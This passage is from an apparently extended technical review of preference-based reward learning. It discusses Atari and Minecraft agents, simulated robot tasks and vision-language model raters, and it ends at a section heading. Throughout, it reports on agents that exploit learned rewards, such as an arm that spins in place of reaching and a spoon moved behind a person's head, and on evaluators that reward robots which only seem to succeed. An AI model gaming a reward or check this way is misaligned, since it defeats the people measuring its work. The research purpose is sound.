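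### Training on a frozen reward model

To test whether it matters that the reward model changes during training, Ibarz and colleagues froze the final reward model from the best run in each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model was still being updated with new labels. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward rose sharply while the game score collapsed.

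Over short periods, the learned rewards in such games matched the score only roughly, and an agent can exploit a reward that comes slightly too early or too late. For example, if the reward model gives a reward when a character is about to pick up a key, the agent may learn to stay beside the key instead of taking it.

If labeling continued, the rater would soon see clips of the hovering character and mark them down, and the next version of the reward model would stop rewarding the hovering. Performance still sometimes dropped for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors, but the researchers found lasting exploitation only when the reward model was frozen. Christiano and colleagues had seen something similar in Pong when they collected all the labels at the start. Some agents learned not to lose points but never learned to score, and played extremely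 long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

Ibarz and colleagues conclude that keeping a person in the loop effectively prevents reward hacking in Atari, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. The frozen reward models apparently came from synthetic labels, since only those experiments had several runs to choose the best from, and synthetic labels reflect every lost point. The agents with human raters also received new labels throughout training, yet they still learned to drop the ball for an easy hit or to avoid danger by doing very little. New labels can correct only faults that raters see and mark down, and here the raters' own preferences had encouraged the faults.

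### Game agents since 2022

More recent game agents tend to be guided by recorded human play, an approach the Atari results support. *AI Finds A Way* describes a 2022 agent for Minecraft, an open-world building game, that first learned from a large collection of human recordings. This often helped it cope with rare and misleading rewards, because human players plan ahead and don't leave behind tools they will need later.

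The official reward still misled this agent, which found a glitch that triggered the reward for making a crafting table without producing a usable table or spending the materials. A version pretrained only on the first few minutes of human games, when players consistently make these tables properly, did not exploit the glitch. A coded reward can therefore mislead as badly as a rater's impression, even when it appears to record a plain fact about the game.

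In *HiSTEVE 1.0*, Tang, Guan and colleagues (2026) also trained a Minecraft agent from human play and then improved it with reinforcement learning. They considered having a vision-language model judge the attempts, but chose to check results directly in the game because this was cheaper and more efficient. Each attempt's score combines verified completion, the furthest verified progress, the cost of the attempt and penalties for failure. Counting only the furthest point reached should prevent the simplest reward pit, since an agent can't earn credit for the same progress twice by going back and repeating it.

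Other researchers have also used comparisons, but based most of them on the game's reward. In *Preference Goal Tuning*, Zhao, Lian and colleagues (2024) adjusted the goal given to two Minecraft agents by contrasting the agents' best and worst attempts. On 17 tasks where the game's reward determined which attempts were best, average performance rose by 72% for one agent and 82% for the other. The researchers left out building tasks, among others, because the game provides no reward for them.

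Zhao and colleagues tested human judgment on a single task, climbing a hill, with 40 good and 40 bad attempts. On a rating scale similar to the one used for chess players, the agent's rating rose from 24.8 to 26.0, with an uncertainty of about 0.9 on each figure. They acknowledge that this ranking is uncertain. The test is too small to show whether raters now shape rewards better than they did in 2018.

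Some systems use less human feedback. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a language model writes reward functions for a racing game, and the system trains an agent on each of the most promising ones. A vision-language model then compares every pair of agents, using video and recorded data from their drives, and a person comments only on the winner. The person can describe a fault in words, which isn't possible with a preference label, but never sees the agents that the vision-language model rejected.

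*Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (2024) trained a game agent on synthetic preferences and notes that most games will need feedback from a real designer, which may contain errors. The Atari experiments therefore remain unusually informative, because they compared human and score-based raters on the same games. Their finding about Enduro has held up least well, because a better algorithm removed the need for the raters' help. Reward pits remain a problem, but recent agents mostly avoid them by checking progress in the game itself, which is impossible for a task such as building an attractive house.

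## Correct labels, wrong feature: errors made by the reward model itself

In the Atari experiments, agents exploited frozen reward models even though the labels apparently came from a program that read the game score, not from raters who could misjudge a clip. Ibarz and colleagues list four reasons why an agent trained on preferences may do badly: the reward model fits the labels poorly, the agent fails to maximise the learned reward, raters make labelling mistakes, or raters want something other than the game score. Reward misidentification doesn't quite match any of these, because the reward model fits the labels well but relies on the wrong feature.

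*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that has to pick up a box large enough to store toys. In every comparison the large box is red and the small one is blue, and the rater always prefers the large box. A reward model can predict all these labels from colour alone, so it may favour a small red box over a large blue one.

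A rater who chose by colour would have given the same labels, so the labels alone can't show whether the rater or the reward model made the mistake.

### Three robot tasks with correct labels

Tien and colleagues ran what they describe as the first systematic study of this failure. They used simulated tasks with a known true reward and had a program label recordings by that reward, so the labels were correct. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm had to bring its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot arm had to bring food on a spoon to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it had to scratch a spot on a person's arm.

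For each task, the researchers trained an expert policy on the true reward, then replaced between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones. This gave them 324 recordings of very different quality. Pairing each recording with every other one gave 52,326 pairs, about 75 times as many as Christiano and colleagues used for a robot task. The reward model's inputs included every quantity that the true reward depends on. The researchers tested the model on 1,770 pairs from 60 new recordings, then used it to train a policy for a million steps.

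| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 0.01 | 0.97 |

The results are averages over three runs. In all three tasks, the reward model gave the bad policy a higher total reward than the good one. In Feeding, the bad policy received 277 and the good one 124. The fault therefore lay in the reward model rather than the reinforcement learning algorithm, which had found behaviour that the reward model overrated.

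The accuracy test missed the problem because the new recordings came from the same mixture of expert and random behaviour as the old ones. Christiano and colleagues also held back about 37% of their labels to guard against overfitting, and that check would have missed it for the same reason.

### A spinning arm and a spoon behind the head

In Reacher, the robot learned to fold its arm and spin very fast. The true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the torques, but in the training recordings, faster arms tended to have slightly higher rewards, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight.

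A small weight was enough because training changed the range of speeds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the learned reward per step is

$$\hat{r} = -d + 0.05\,\omega$$

where $d$ is the distance to the target in metres and $\omega$ is the speed of rotation in radians per second. If no arm in the training recordings turns faster than 2, speed adds at most 0.1. An arm resting on the target then earns 0, and one turning at 2 while 0.3 metres away earns −0.2, so the reward model ranks them correctly. But an arm that spins at 20 while 0.3 metres away earns 0.7, more than a perfect reach.

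In Feeding, the mistake involved a feature that did matter, the spoon's position. Let $y$ be that position along a line through the mouth, positive in front and negative behind. The designers want the spoon close to the mouth, so the reward should contain $-|y|$. Nearly all the training recordings showed the spoon approaching from the front, where $-|y|$ and $-y$ are equal, and the reward model learned something like $-y$. When the spoon is 10 centimetres behind the mouth, $-|y|$ is −10 but $-y$ is +10. The robot therefore learned to move the spoon towards the back of the person's head and even behind it.

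The Itch Scratching robot made the same mistake about distance. Its reward model also favoured certain movements of two arm joints, so the robot turned the last section of its arm in circles near the itch.

All three policies did things that the training recordings rarely or never showed. To discourage this, Tien and colleagues tried penalising the agent for straying from those recordings, as in the earlier work on correlated proxies. They used a network to estimate how far the agent had strayed. The agent learned to exploit the penalty as well, and its performance got even worse.

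### What made the failure more likely

Much of the problem in Reacher came from irrelevant inputs. The reward model received the angles and speeds of the joints and the coordinates of the target, although the true reward used none of them directly. Removing these inputs drastically improved performance, and the more of them the researchers left in, the worse the policy did. In Feeding, removing irrelevant inputs did not help, because the reward model had misused a relevant one.

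*Boosting Robustness in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Sparsity* (2024) examines a related problem in which the inputs include many randomly generated features. These features can match good behaviour only by coincidence, and the coincidence should be less likely to last with more data. But the speed of the Reacher arm would probably show the same correlation in more recordings produced in the same way.

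Two kinds of flawed labelling also led to far worse policies than error-free labels did. One simulated rater chose according to the Bradley-Terry probabilities and got fewer than 3% of the pairs wrong. Another skipped pairs in which both recordings were poor. Yet the reward models' test accuracy was at least as high as with error-free labels, and with the first rater's noisy labels, one reward model was closer to the true reward on the training recordings by a measure called EPIC. The second rater is particularly informative because skipping a pair only means that the reward model learns less about the differences between bad behaviours, without making any other label wrong.

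Larger reward models did not reliably help. With the full set of comparisons, performance on Feeding improved steadily as the reward model grew, but performance on Reacher improved at first and then fell below its starting point.

In Feeding, more labels improved the policy, raising its success rate from 0.06 with 780 comparisons to 0.44 with 7,140 and 0.60 with 52,326. But at every size, the reward model still gave the policy trained on it a higher total than the policy trained on the true reward. More labels corrected this kind of ranking error only in an additional experiment with the simulated runner Cheetah. There, a reward model trained on 780 comparisons scored a bad policy above a good one. With 7,140 comparisons, the two scored about the same, and with 52,326 the good policy scored well above the bad one. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the task, whose true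 reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was directly available to the reward model. The policy trained on the best of these reward models still succeeded only a third of the time, because the reinforcement learning algorithm had not found the behaviour that the reward model scored highest.

Scratching an itch is much harder to describe, because the tool has to touch the right spot, a certain distance from where it last touched, without pressing too hard. The reward model's inputs contained enough information to determine this, but it failed even with more data, a larger network, perfect labels and no irrelevant inputs. Performance rose sharply once the researchers added an input indicating whether a scratch had just occurred. They suspect that the reward model more easily learns to use a few features that correlate with good behaviour throughout a recording than a combination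 that matters only at certain moments.

### A reward model that cannot see the food

In another version of Feeding, the researchers withheld some of the inputs that the true reward depends on, including those about the food. The labels still reflected what happened to the food. The robot learned to bring the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and its success rate was 0.04, compared with 0.97 when all the relevant inputs were included. The rate in the main experiment was 0.60, so results for this task evidently vary between set-ups, but not by enough to explain the drop to 0.04.

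The task was still possible without seeing the food. A policy that lacked this information but trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time, because it learned from the reward which movements kept the food on the spoon.

A rater who can't see the food could produce the same behaviour. If the camera shows the spoon but not what is on it, the rater will probably prefer the clip in which the spoon gets closest to the mouth, and the robot will learn to deliver an empty spoon. That rater's labels would contain little or no information about spilling, so the rater would need a better view, and adding a food sensor to the reward model would not help. The labels in the experiment by Tien and colleagues did contain that information, but the reward model needed more inputs to make use of it. Instead, it put too much weight on the distance to the mouth and some on a joint angle and parts of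 the robot's action that had nothing to do with the true reward.

### Features that always appear together

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) looks more closely at how the choice of recordings causes this failure. The researchers used labels generated from the true reward and trained new agents on the finished reward models, as Ibarz and colleagues had done in Atari. In their Cheetah experiments, they varied how long the original agent practised between rounds of labelling, while keeping the number of comparisons the same. More practice made the original agent better but the new agents worse, probably because a well-practised agent produces mostly good clips, which teach the reward model little about a beginner's clumsy movements. A robot's good performance is therefore weak evidence that its reward model is sound.

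They also used a small grid world with two rooms, where the agent was supposed to stay in the inner one. The original agent rarely left that room, so the reward model had little data about the outer one and sometimes gave it a very high reward by accident. Averaging five reward models removed the problem, because the models rarely made the same mistake. Averaging would presumably help less with the spinning arm, since all five models would learn from recordings with the same correlation.

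*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* introduced six small grid-world tasks designed to cause this kind of confusion. In some, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and settles when it stops. A good agent walks straight to the goal and stops there, so still water signals success in most recordings. But the water also settles if the agent stops anywhere else. In other tasks, the goal is usually in the same place during training, or the key the agent must fetch is usually yellow. At most 10% of the recordings showed poor performance, to imitate real settings in which failures are damaging and therefore rare.

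The proposed remedy selects the recordings whose ranking would be most informative for the reward model and sorts them from best to worst. If A beats B and B beats C, the system adds the label that A beats C without asking the rater. In a test with 25 runs of each method, ordinary preference learning failed 6 times and this method twice, a difference that could be due to chance ($p = 0.08$). Ordinary learning needed 10 times as many labelled pairs to become as consistent, but only five times as many questions to the rater, because the new method had also used 150 questions for sorting. In the runs that succeeded, the reward model had apparently found the right feature in similar data. Both the right feature and the wrong one fit the labels, and chance in training helped determine which one the model learned.

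*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) shows formally that separating the effects of several features requires every combination of them to have some chance of appearing in the comparisons. The paper is about language models, but the argument also applies to robots. If two features always occur together, no number of labels can separate them, and if they nearly always do, separating them takes a great many labels. Suppose the larger box is blue in 2% of 700 comparisons. Only 14 labels then distinguish size from colour, and a reward model that judges purely by colour is still 98% accurate. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore recommend designing comparisons to break such correlations instead of collecting whatever comes up in use.

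Hwang and colleagues measured how badly a reward model can do when the correlation reverses. Their simulated robot arm had to handle the larger of two cubes, which was always the same colour in training for a given task. A program generated the labels, and the reward model worked from camera images. The figures are for a standard reward model trained on each task separately:

| Task | Accuracy with the training colours | Accuracy with the colours swapped |
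|---|---|---|
| Pick up the larger cube | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Pull the larger cube | 100% | 5.3% |

These accuracies are far below the 50% expected from guessing. Such low results would be expected if the reward model relied almost entirely on colour, because swapping the colours would then reverse nearly all its predictions. When the model received the state of the simulated scene instead of images, its accuracy on the first task fell only from 98% to 54%.

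In a version with two tasks and no images, raising the number of comparisons from 200 to 2,000 per task barely helped the standard method. Training one reward model on four tasks helped more, because the larger cube was red in two of them and blue in the others. With images, the four-task model's accuracy after the swap rose to 53% for picking and 59% for pulling. Hwang and colleagues got better results by adding a short reason to each label, such as "the cube is larger".

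Changing the scene can also break a correlation. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), a robot arm had to learn a feature that depended on the arm's distance from a laptop. Corrections to the arm's movements were not enough, because every model associated the feature with the area where the laptop and a cup had first stood. After examples in which the laptop moved away, one type of model learned that the feature depended on the laptop. The study used corrections instead of preference labels, but raters could compare clips in rearranged scenes for the same purpose.

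### Asking the same raters again

When a robot trained on preferences behaves badly, either the raters or the reward model may have made the mistake. To find out which, the designers can show the raters the robot's new behaviour next to behaviour known to be good, such as a human demonstration or a recording from an earlier policy.

Before doing so, they should check that the reward model scores the new behaviour higher. If it doesn't, the agent has failed to maximise the reward, as in the largest Cheetah experiment. If it does, the original raters compare the two behaviours from the same camera angle and under the same instructions, without knowing which is which. If they reject the new behaviour, the reward model made the error, and if they approve of it, they share the error.

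| Behaviour after training | Likely verdict of the original raters | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|
| The Reacher arm spins away from the target | Reject | Reward model |
| The spoon moves behind the person's head | Reject | Reward model |
| The runner goes so fast that it strains its joints | Approve | Raters |
| The gripper hides the object and seems to grasp it | Approve | Raters |
| The robot spills the food | Reject if the video shows the food, otherwise perhaps approve | Depends on the view |

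The test needs few comparisons. In Feeding, the learned totals are 277 for the bad policy and 124 for the good one, which implies that a rater should almost always prefer the bad policy. If raters choose the good one in 15 of 20 independent comparisons, the reward model is clearly wrong about their preferences. If they had no preference, the chance of their choosing the good policy at least 15 times would be only about 2%.

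Raters' approval of a behaviour suggests that the error is theirs only when the designers have other evidence that the behaviour is bad, such as torque readings. Otherwise, the raters may be right. If raters reject the behaviour, the reward model departs from their judgment, but they could still be wrong about something else. The clips must also be long enough to show the fault, since raters can't recognise a reward pit in a 1.7-second clip.

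*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses nearly the same comparison to correct a reward, but starts from a hand-written one. In each round, a rater compares the current policy's behaviour with a reference policy's, and the method learns a correction to the reward. Where the original reward already matches the rater's preference, the method is designed to leave it unchanged. Where they differ, it mainly lowers the reward for the rejected behaviour instead of raising it for the preferred one, because most known cases of reward hacking involve a reward that is too high for some behaviour. The method outperformed learning a reward from scratch on several reward-hacking benchmarks with simulated raters.

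Even when the source of the error is known, more labels of the same kind may not correct it. Tien and colleagues repeatedly took 10 recordings from the latest policy, had their program compare them with one another and with the earlier recordings, and continued training the reward model and the policy. After 50 rounds, the reward model still predicted labels very accurately and the policy still performed badly. Possibly the new labels ruled out particular bad recordings without showing which feature was wrong, so the policy could switch to another behaviour that the reward model overrated.

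## Systematic misjudgement compared with random label noise, in people and in AI raters

The damage from raters' errors depends on which clips they misjudge. A rater who occasionally presses the wrong button makes mistakes on clips of every kind, while a rater who judges by speed is wrong in every comparison where the faster robot did worse, and in no others.

### Coin flips and consistent mistakes

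Suppose a careful rater would prefer clip 1 with probability $q$, and a random slip reverses each answer with probability $\varepsilon$. The recorded labels then favour clip 1 with probability

$$q' = (1-\varepsilon)\,q + \varepsilon\,(1-q) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2\varepsilon)\left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

As long as the slip rate $\varepsilon$ is below 0.5, raters still choose the better clip more often than the worse one. The better clip's lead shrinks to 80% of its original size with 10% slips and to 20% with 40% slips, but more labels can make up for this. If raters would otherwise always agree about a pair and 40% of their answers are slips, 100 answers should split about 60 to 40, which puts the better clip two standard errors ahead.

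With a systematic error, $\varepsilon$ differs from pair to pair. The runner with hidden joint strain, for example, does worse the further its speed rises above 2.5. Suppose 10% of the pairs compare two speeds above 2.5, the rest compare two speeds below it, and the rater always picks the faster clip. Then 10% of the labels are wrong, the same share as for a careless rater who errs at random one time in ten. But all the errors fall in the fast pairs, where $\varepsilon$ is 1 and so $q' = 1-q$, and the ranking of those speeds stays reversed however many labels are collected.

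### Scripted raters with human-like faults

Researchers usually test how well a method works with imperfect raters by writing programs designed to make mistakes. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) defines six scripted raters, all based on a task's true reward.

| Scripted rater | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher total reward |
| Stoc | Picks according to the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so it is often wrong about close pairs |
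| Mistake | Reverses 10% of the oracle's answers at random |
| Skip | Gives no answer when both clips have a low total |
| Equal | Declares a tie when the totals are close |
| Myopic | Counts each step 0.9 times as much as the next one, so the end of the clip matters most |

Only the Mistake rater errs purely at random. The Myopic rater's errors depend on what is in the clip, because it gives a step ten before the end about a third as much weight as the last one and so favours clips that end well.

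Lee and colleagues tested two learning algorithms on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both algorithms did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal raters, but often did badly with Mistake and Stoc. On the hardest walking task, calling ties or skipping pairs worked better than answering every pair correctly, although Tien and colleagues got worse policies from a rater who skipped poor pairs. Lee and colleagues say that their raters may not exactly match any real person. In particular, none of them prefers a visible feature to the goal.

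### Filtering out surprising labels

One way to cope with wrong labels is to find and remove them. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors, so early in training the reward model often assigns a low probability to wrong labels. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to filter labels.

The threshold comes from a short argument. Suppose the loss on every correct label is at most $\rho$. The reward model then gives the right answer a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$, which leaves at most $1-e^{-\rho}$ for the wrong one. The loss on a wrong label is therefore at least

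$$-\log\left(1-e^{-\rho}\right) \approx -\log\rho + \frac{\rho}{2}$$

With $\rho = 0.1$, the base threshold is 2.35. RIME adds an allowance to it, because unfamiliar behaviour can make correct labels look unlikely too, and shrinks that allowance over time. It trains on labels whose loss is below the threshold and sets aside those above it. If the loss exceeds 6.9, meaning the reward model gave the rater's answer a probability below 1 in 1,000, RIME reverses the label and trains on it.

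Cheng and colleagues reversed 30% of the labels at random and compared RIME with PEBBLE, the algorithm it builds on. A simulated walker scored 741 with RIME and 431 with PEBBLE, and a robot arm pressed a button in 80% of attempts with RIME and 22% with PEBBLE. Part of the gain came from training the reward model before the first labels arrived, because RIME's filter makes more mistakes when it starts from an untrained model. With half as many labels, RIME's walker score fell to 493 and its button-pressing success rate to 39%.

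Cheng and colleagues then asked five students, who had no background in robotics and knew only the goal, to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips. Nearly 40% of the 100 labels disagreed with a reward function that experts had written, yet the robot trained with RIME learned to do several flips in a row. Some of those disagreements may not have been errors, because the reward function came from Christiano and colleagues, who had produced a more elegant flip with human labels than with that function. The experiment also doesn't show which pairs the students got wrong, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that human errors may differ from simulated ones.

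A consistent bias can defeat this kind of filter, because the reward model learns the bias and then predicts it. Suppose the runner's reward model has learned to score clips by speed. For clips at speeds 5 and 2.5, it gives the biased rater's wrong answer a probability of 0.92. The loss on that label is only 0.08, so the filter keeps it. If another rater knows about the strain and picks the slower clip, the loss on that correct label is 2.58. This is above the threshold of 2.35, so the filter sets the label aside unless the allowance prevents this. For clips at speeds 10 and 2.5, the loss on the correct label is 7.5, and the filter reverses it.

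### Errors that depend on the clips

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested RIME with errors that follow features of the clips. They define a noise function $N$ as the probability that a rater gives the wrong answer, given the right answer and certain features of the two clips. If $P_o$ is the preference of an oracle that knows the true reward, the imperfect rater prefers clip 1 with probability

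$$P_n(1 \succ 2) = P_o(1 \succ 2)\,(1-N) + P_o(2 \succ 1)\,N$$

When $N$ is the same for every pair, this is the coin flip described earlier, which they call uniform noise. When $N$ varies with the clips, they call the noise feature-dependent.

The noise variants represent different reasons a rater might err. Two clips may look almost the same. Large torques may make a movement look unstable and so hard to judge. A pair may also be ambiguous, and the variant for this case selects pairs whose predicted total rewards are nearly equal under the current reward model. Hybrid noise combines this last criterion with one of the others.

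The researchers used three simulated walking and running tasks and three robot-arm tasks. They reversed 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels and trained five agents in each condition. The table gives average scores with RIME at 40% noise. Higher scores are better. HalfCheetah is a version of the runner Cheetah.

| Noise | Which labels it reverses | HalfCheetah | Walker | Button Press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
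| Uniform | Randomly chosen ones | 309 | 120 | 1,238 |
| Similarity | Pairs of clips that are close together | 270 | 360 | 548 |
| Magnitude | Pairs that differ greatly in torque (for Button Press, in gripper movement) | 114 | 271 | 2,907 |
| Margin | Pairs that the reward model scores almost equally | 2 | 113 | 68 |
| Distance hybrid | Pairs chosen by similarity and margin together | 0.04 | 170 | 362 |
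| Magnitude hybrid | Pairs chosen by magnitude and margin together | 79 | 90 | Not tested |

With the same share of wrong labels, the HalfCheetah score was 309 or almost nothing, depending on which labels were wrong. Structured noise sometimes did less harm than uniform noise, and in Walker the score was three times as high with similarity noise. Li and colleagues suggest that similar clips usually deserve similar rewards, so confusing them does little harm. But similarity noise more than halved the score in Button Press. In Walker, the score fell from 360 to 94 when the researchers measured similarity between compressed versions of the clips.

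Across the three walking and running tasks, structured noise did more harm than uniform noise in 20 of 24 comparisons at a noise rate of 10%, 11 at 20%, 18 at 30% and 16 at 40%. These counts include an adversarial variant, which reverses labels where the wrong answer best fits the current reward model, so that RIME's filter should miss the errors. In Walker, even this variant did less harm than uniform noise at every rate.

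The filter probably caused much of the collapse in HalfCheetah. PEBBLE, which has no filter, scored 280 with the same distance-hybrid noise, although its runs varied widely. When the wrong labels fall where the reward model is unsure, they don't look unlikely, so a filter can keep them and the reward model then learns from them. Li and colleagues got better results in Walker by down-weighting or leaving out the pairs most likely to be mislabelled. That requires knowing what kind of mistake the rater makes, which they call a strict assumption.

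All of these errors are label reversals generated by a program, and the researchers leave studies with people to future work. Margin noise and the hybrids depend on the reward model's current predictions, which no human rater sees, so they are more useful as stress tests than as descriptions of human error. For magnitude hybrid noise, the researchers tried several ways of weighting the two criteria and reported the one that worked best as noise.

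The feature-dependent noise that Li and colleagues simulate makes the rater choose the worse clip, whichever one that is. A rater who judges by speed instead chooses the faster clip, which is often the right answer. The reward model can then learn a simple rule that is mostly right, which may make the errors even harder to filter out. Apart from small studies, such as the one in which volunteers misjudged which robot was faster, nobody has measured how often people rating robot clips make either kind of mistake.

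### Vision-language models as raters

AI raters make it easier to study such mistakes, because researchers can collect thousands of their answers cheaply. Li and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, a family of vision-language models. For each pair of images, the model first described both images and how they differed with respect to the task's goal. It then chose the image closer to that goal or marked the pair as uncertain, in which case the researchers dropped it. The two tasks were CartPole, in which a cart has to keep a pole upright, and one in which a robot arm has to move a football into a goal.

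The researchers also trained agents on labels with the same share of random errors. Returns are negative in CartPole, so a return closer to zero is better.

| Task | Model size (billions of parameters) | Wrong labels | Return with the model's labels | Return with as many random errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 7 | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 |
| CartPole | 32 | 7.0% | −158 | −22 |
| CartPole | 72 | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |
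| Soccer | 7 | 46.3% | 5 | 67 |
| Soccer | 32 | 35.6% | 301 | 362 |
| Soccer | 72 | 29.6% | 85 | 3 |

The smallest model mislabelled CartPole image pairs almost as often as random guessing would, yet its labels produced a far better policy than labels with random errors at the same rate. Most of its mistakes involved similar images, such as two poles leaning at nearly the same angle in opposite directions. As a made-up example, suppose 90% of pairs are nearly tied and the model guesses on them, but it labels 90% of the remaining pairs correctly. It is then wrong on 46% of all pairs but only 10% of the pairs where the answer matters. Random errors at the same rate would mislabel 46% of those pairs too.

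The two larger models did not show this advantage. Their CartPole labels did worse than labels with random errors at the same rate. The researchers ran the larger models only once, so chance may explain the difference.

No model's labels taught the arm to solve the soccer task. Again, many of the mistakes involved similar images. Sometimes the goal almost hid the ball, which could have misled a person too. But in one image, the model described the ball as out of view when it was already in the goal. A person looking for the ball would probably have found it.

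### Apparent success in robot reward models

Qwen2.5-VL is weak by the standards of late 2026. Newer models and reward models trained on robot data do better, but many still reward robots that only seem to succeed. In their November 2026 survey, Liang and colleagues tested 27 AI evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks. Annotators marked when the robot achieved part of a task and when it lost that progress.

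One test of AI evaluators used 34 failed attempts in which the robot made convincing movements without the required effect, or broke a condition in its instructions. Flora-Rewarder scored 3% of these failures at least as high as a typical successful attempt at the same task. The rate was 6% for GPT-6.1 Sol, 9% for ROBOMETER, 50% for VLAC-Cut and 72% for VLAC-8B. The best three models rarely made this mistake, but with 34 videos their rates correspond to only one to three mistakes each.

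Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, found similar faults in reward models for generated videos of robots. When they trained video generators on two standard reward models, VideoAlign and UnifiedReward-Flex, some videos scored well without showing a successful task. Some hid physical defects behind blur, shadows or objects, which had the same effect as the robot hand that blocked the human raters' view. In others, the robot barely moved, the background lost its detail, or the scene seemed to match the instruction but broke the laws of physics.

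Both reward models gave a positive score to all 60 test clips that showed a failure or hid the outcome. The test is harsh on these models because they rate general qualities such as image quality, and a positive score isn't necessarily high. But two general-purpose vision-language models, asked to score the clips against the task, also gave positive rewards, one to 50 of the clips and the other to 57.

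The researchers then built a more careful evaluator around the same two general-purpose models. It describes the video before it sees the instruction, checks a fixed list of requirements and uses motion tracking to examine doubtful moments. The number of positive rewards fell to 0 with one model and 3 with the other. Most of the improvement came from a rule that gives zero reward if the task has clearly failed or if essential content isn't visible. Without that rule, the numbers were 48 and 51.

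The evaluator's scoring formula explains why this rule matters so much. Let $T$, $P$ and $V$ be scores between 0 and 1 for task completion, physical plausibility and visual quality. Without the rule, the reward is

$$R = (0.7\,T + 0.2\,P + 0.1\,V)\,(0.5 + 0.5\,P)$$

A clear and plausible video of a complete failure has $T = 0$ and $P = V = 1$, so it earns 0.3. The evaluator can therefore detect the failure and still reward the clip for looking good. These results may be optimistic, because the researchers refined their system on the same clips and used automatic rather than human reference labels.

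Both people and AI raters can mistake a convincing movement for a completed task, and neither can see what the camera doesn't capture. AI raters also make mistakes because of how they learn and how researchers prompt them.

### Mistakes that come from training and prompting

Many robot reward models learn to score later frames higher, because a common label for frame $t$ of $T$ in a successful demonstration is $t/T$, the share of the recording that has passed. In ROBOMETER, Liang and colleagues use this label for expert recordings. They argue that it makes little sense for failed attempts, in which progress can rise and fall, so they use only comparisons for those. They also sample the same number of frames from every recording so that the reward model can't use length as a sign of quality. ROBOMETER was 32% better, in relative terms, than the best earlier models at telling successful attempts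 from poorer ones.

These measures only partly solved the problem. In the survey's tests, ROBOMETER's score fell in 55% of the one-second steps in which a robot lost something it had already achieved. But most setbacks are of other kinds, such as dropping an object on the way. ROBOMETER's score still rose in 74% of all the steps in which the robot moved further from completing its task.

Nearly two thirds of the evaluators in the survey followed elapsed time more closely than actual progress in most of the recordings where the two differed. A common test of reward models would miss this because it only checks whether scores rise during successful recordings, so a program that reads only the clock gets a perfect result.

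General-purpose models detected dropped objects more readily than objects in the wrong place. When the robot had put something in the wrong place, they detected a setback in 4% to 35% of cases when comparing two neighbouring moments, and in at most 6% when scoring a whole recording. Putting an object down looks like progress unless the evaluator checks where it was supposed to go. This resembles a person answering an easier question instead of a hard one, but the study did not include human ratings of the same videos under the same conditions.

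The form of the question also affects what AI raters report about things they can't see. In 22 videos, the camera showed nothing relevant to the task. Six of the seven general-purpose models still reported progress in 55% to 99% of cases when they had to say whether the later of two moments was better or worse. When the same models scored every moment of a video, their scores stayed nearly constant. Some of the false progress therefore came from a question that did not allow "I can't tell".

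An AI rater's scores can contradict its own comparisons of the same items. *TrustRoboReward* collected scores from 1 to 5 for single items and choices between two items, all from GPT-5-mini. The items were robot videos and answers to questions about the videos. In 20.15% of the pairs, the item that won the comparison had the lower score. The comparisons agreed better with human judgment, so the method changes the scores to fit them.

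Suppose clips 1 to 4 have scores of 2, 1, 5 and 3, and the comparisons rank them, from worst to best, as clip 2, clip 4, clip 1 and clip 3. In that order the scores are 1, 3, 2 and 5, so the scores of clips 4 and 1 are out of order. The method replaces both scores with their average, 2.5, and rounds it up to 3.

This removes all such contradictions from the training data. On new examples, the trained model's scores and choices agreed 71.90% of the time, against 68.09% for GPT-5-mini and 57.26% for the earlier model RoboReward-4B. But a consistent rater can still be wrong, and if GPT-5-mini consistently picks the clip that looks more successful, the method will change the scores to match.

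How much these errors matter depends on what the scores are used for. In the survey, Liang and colleagues ranked all the attempts by RoboReward's final scores. Of the top tenth, 93% were complete successes, compared with 47% of a random selection. RoboReward is therefore useful for choosing good recordings to learn from. But of the evaluators trained on robot data, it was the worst at detecting setbacks during an attempt, so its scores would do little to train a robot to avoid them.

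Training a robot on an AI rater's scores, like training it on human labels, can make hidden errors more common. The survey cites work by Tian and colleagues in which learned reward models gave too much reward to unsafe or only superficially correct behaviour on a real robot, while human evaluators rejected it. It also cites *CriticHack*, a test in which training policies on a fixed learned reward could make robots complete their task more often but also handle the wrong object more often.

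## Measuring the distance between a learned reward and the intended one

Designers want to find a faulty reward before they train a robot on it. In simulation, they can often test a learned reward by comparing it directly with the true one. This comparison is difficult because two rewards can look very different and still train the same behaviour. They can also train very different behaviour despite agreeing closely on every available recording.

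### Why held-out labels are a weak test

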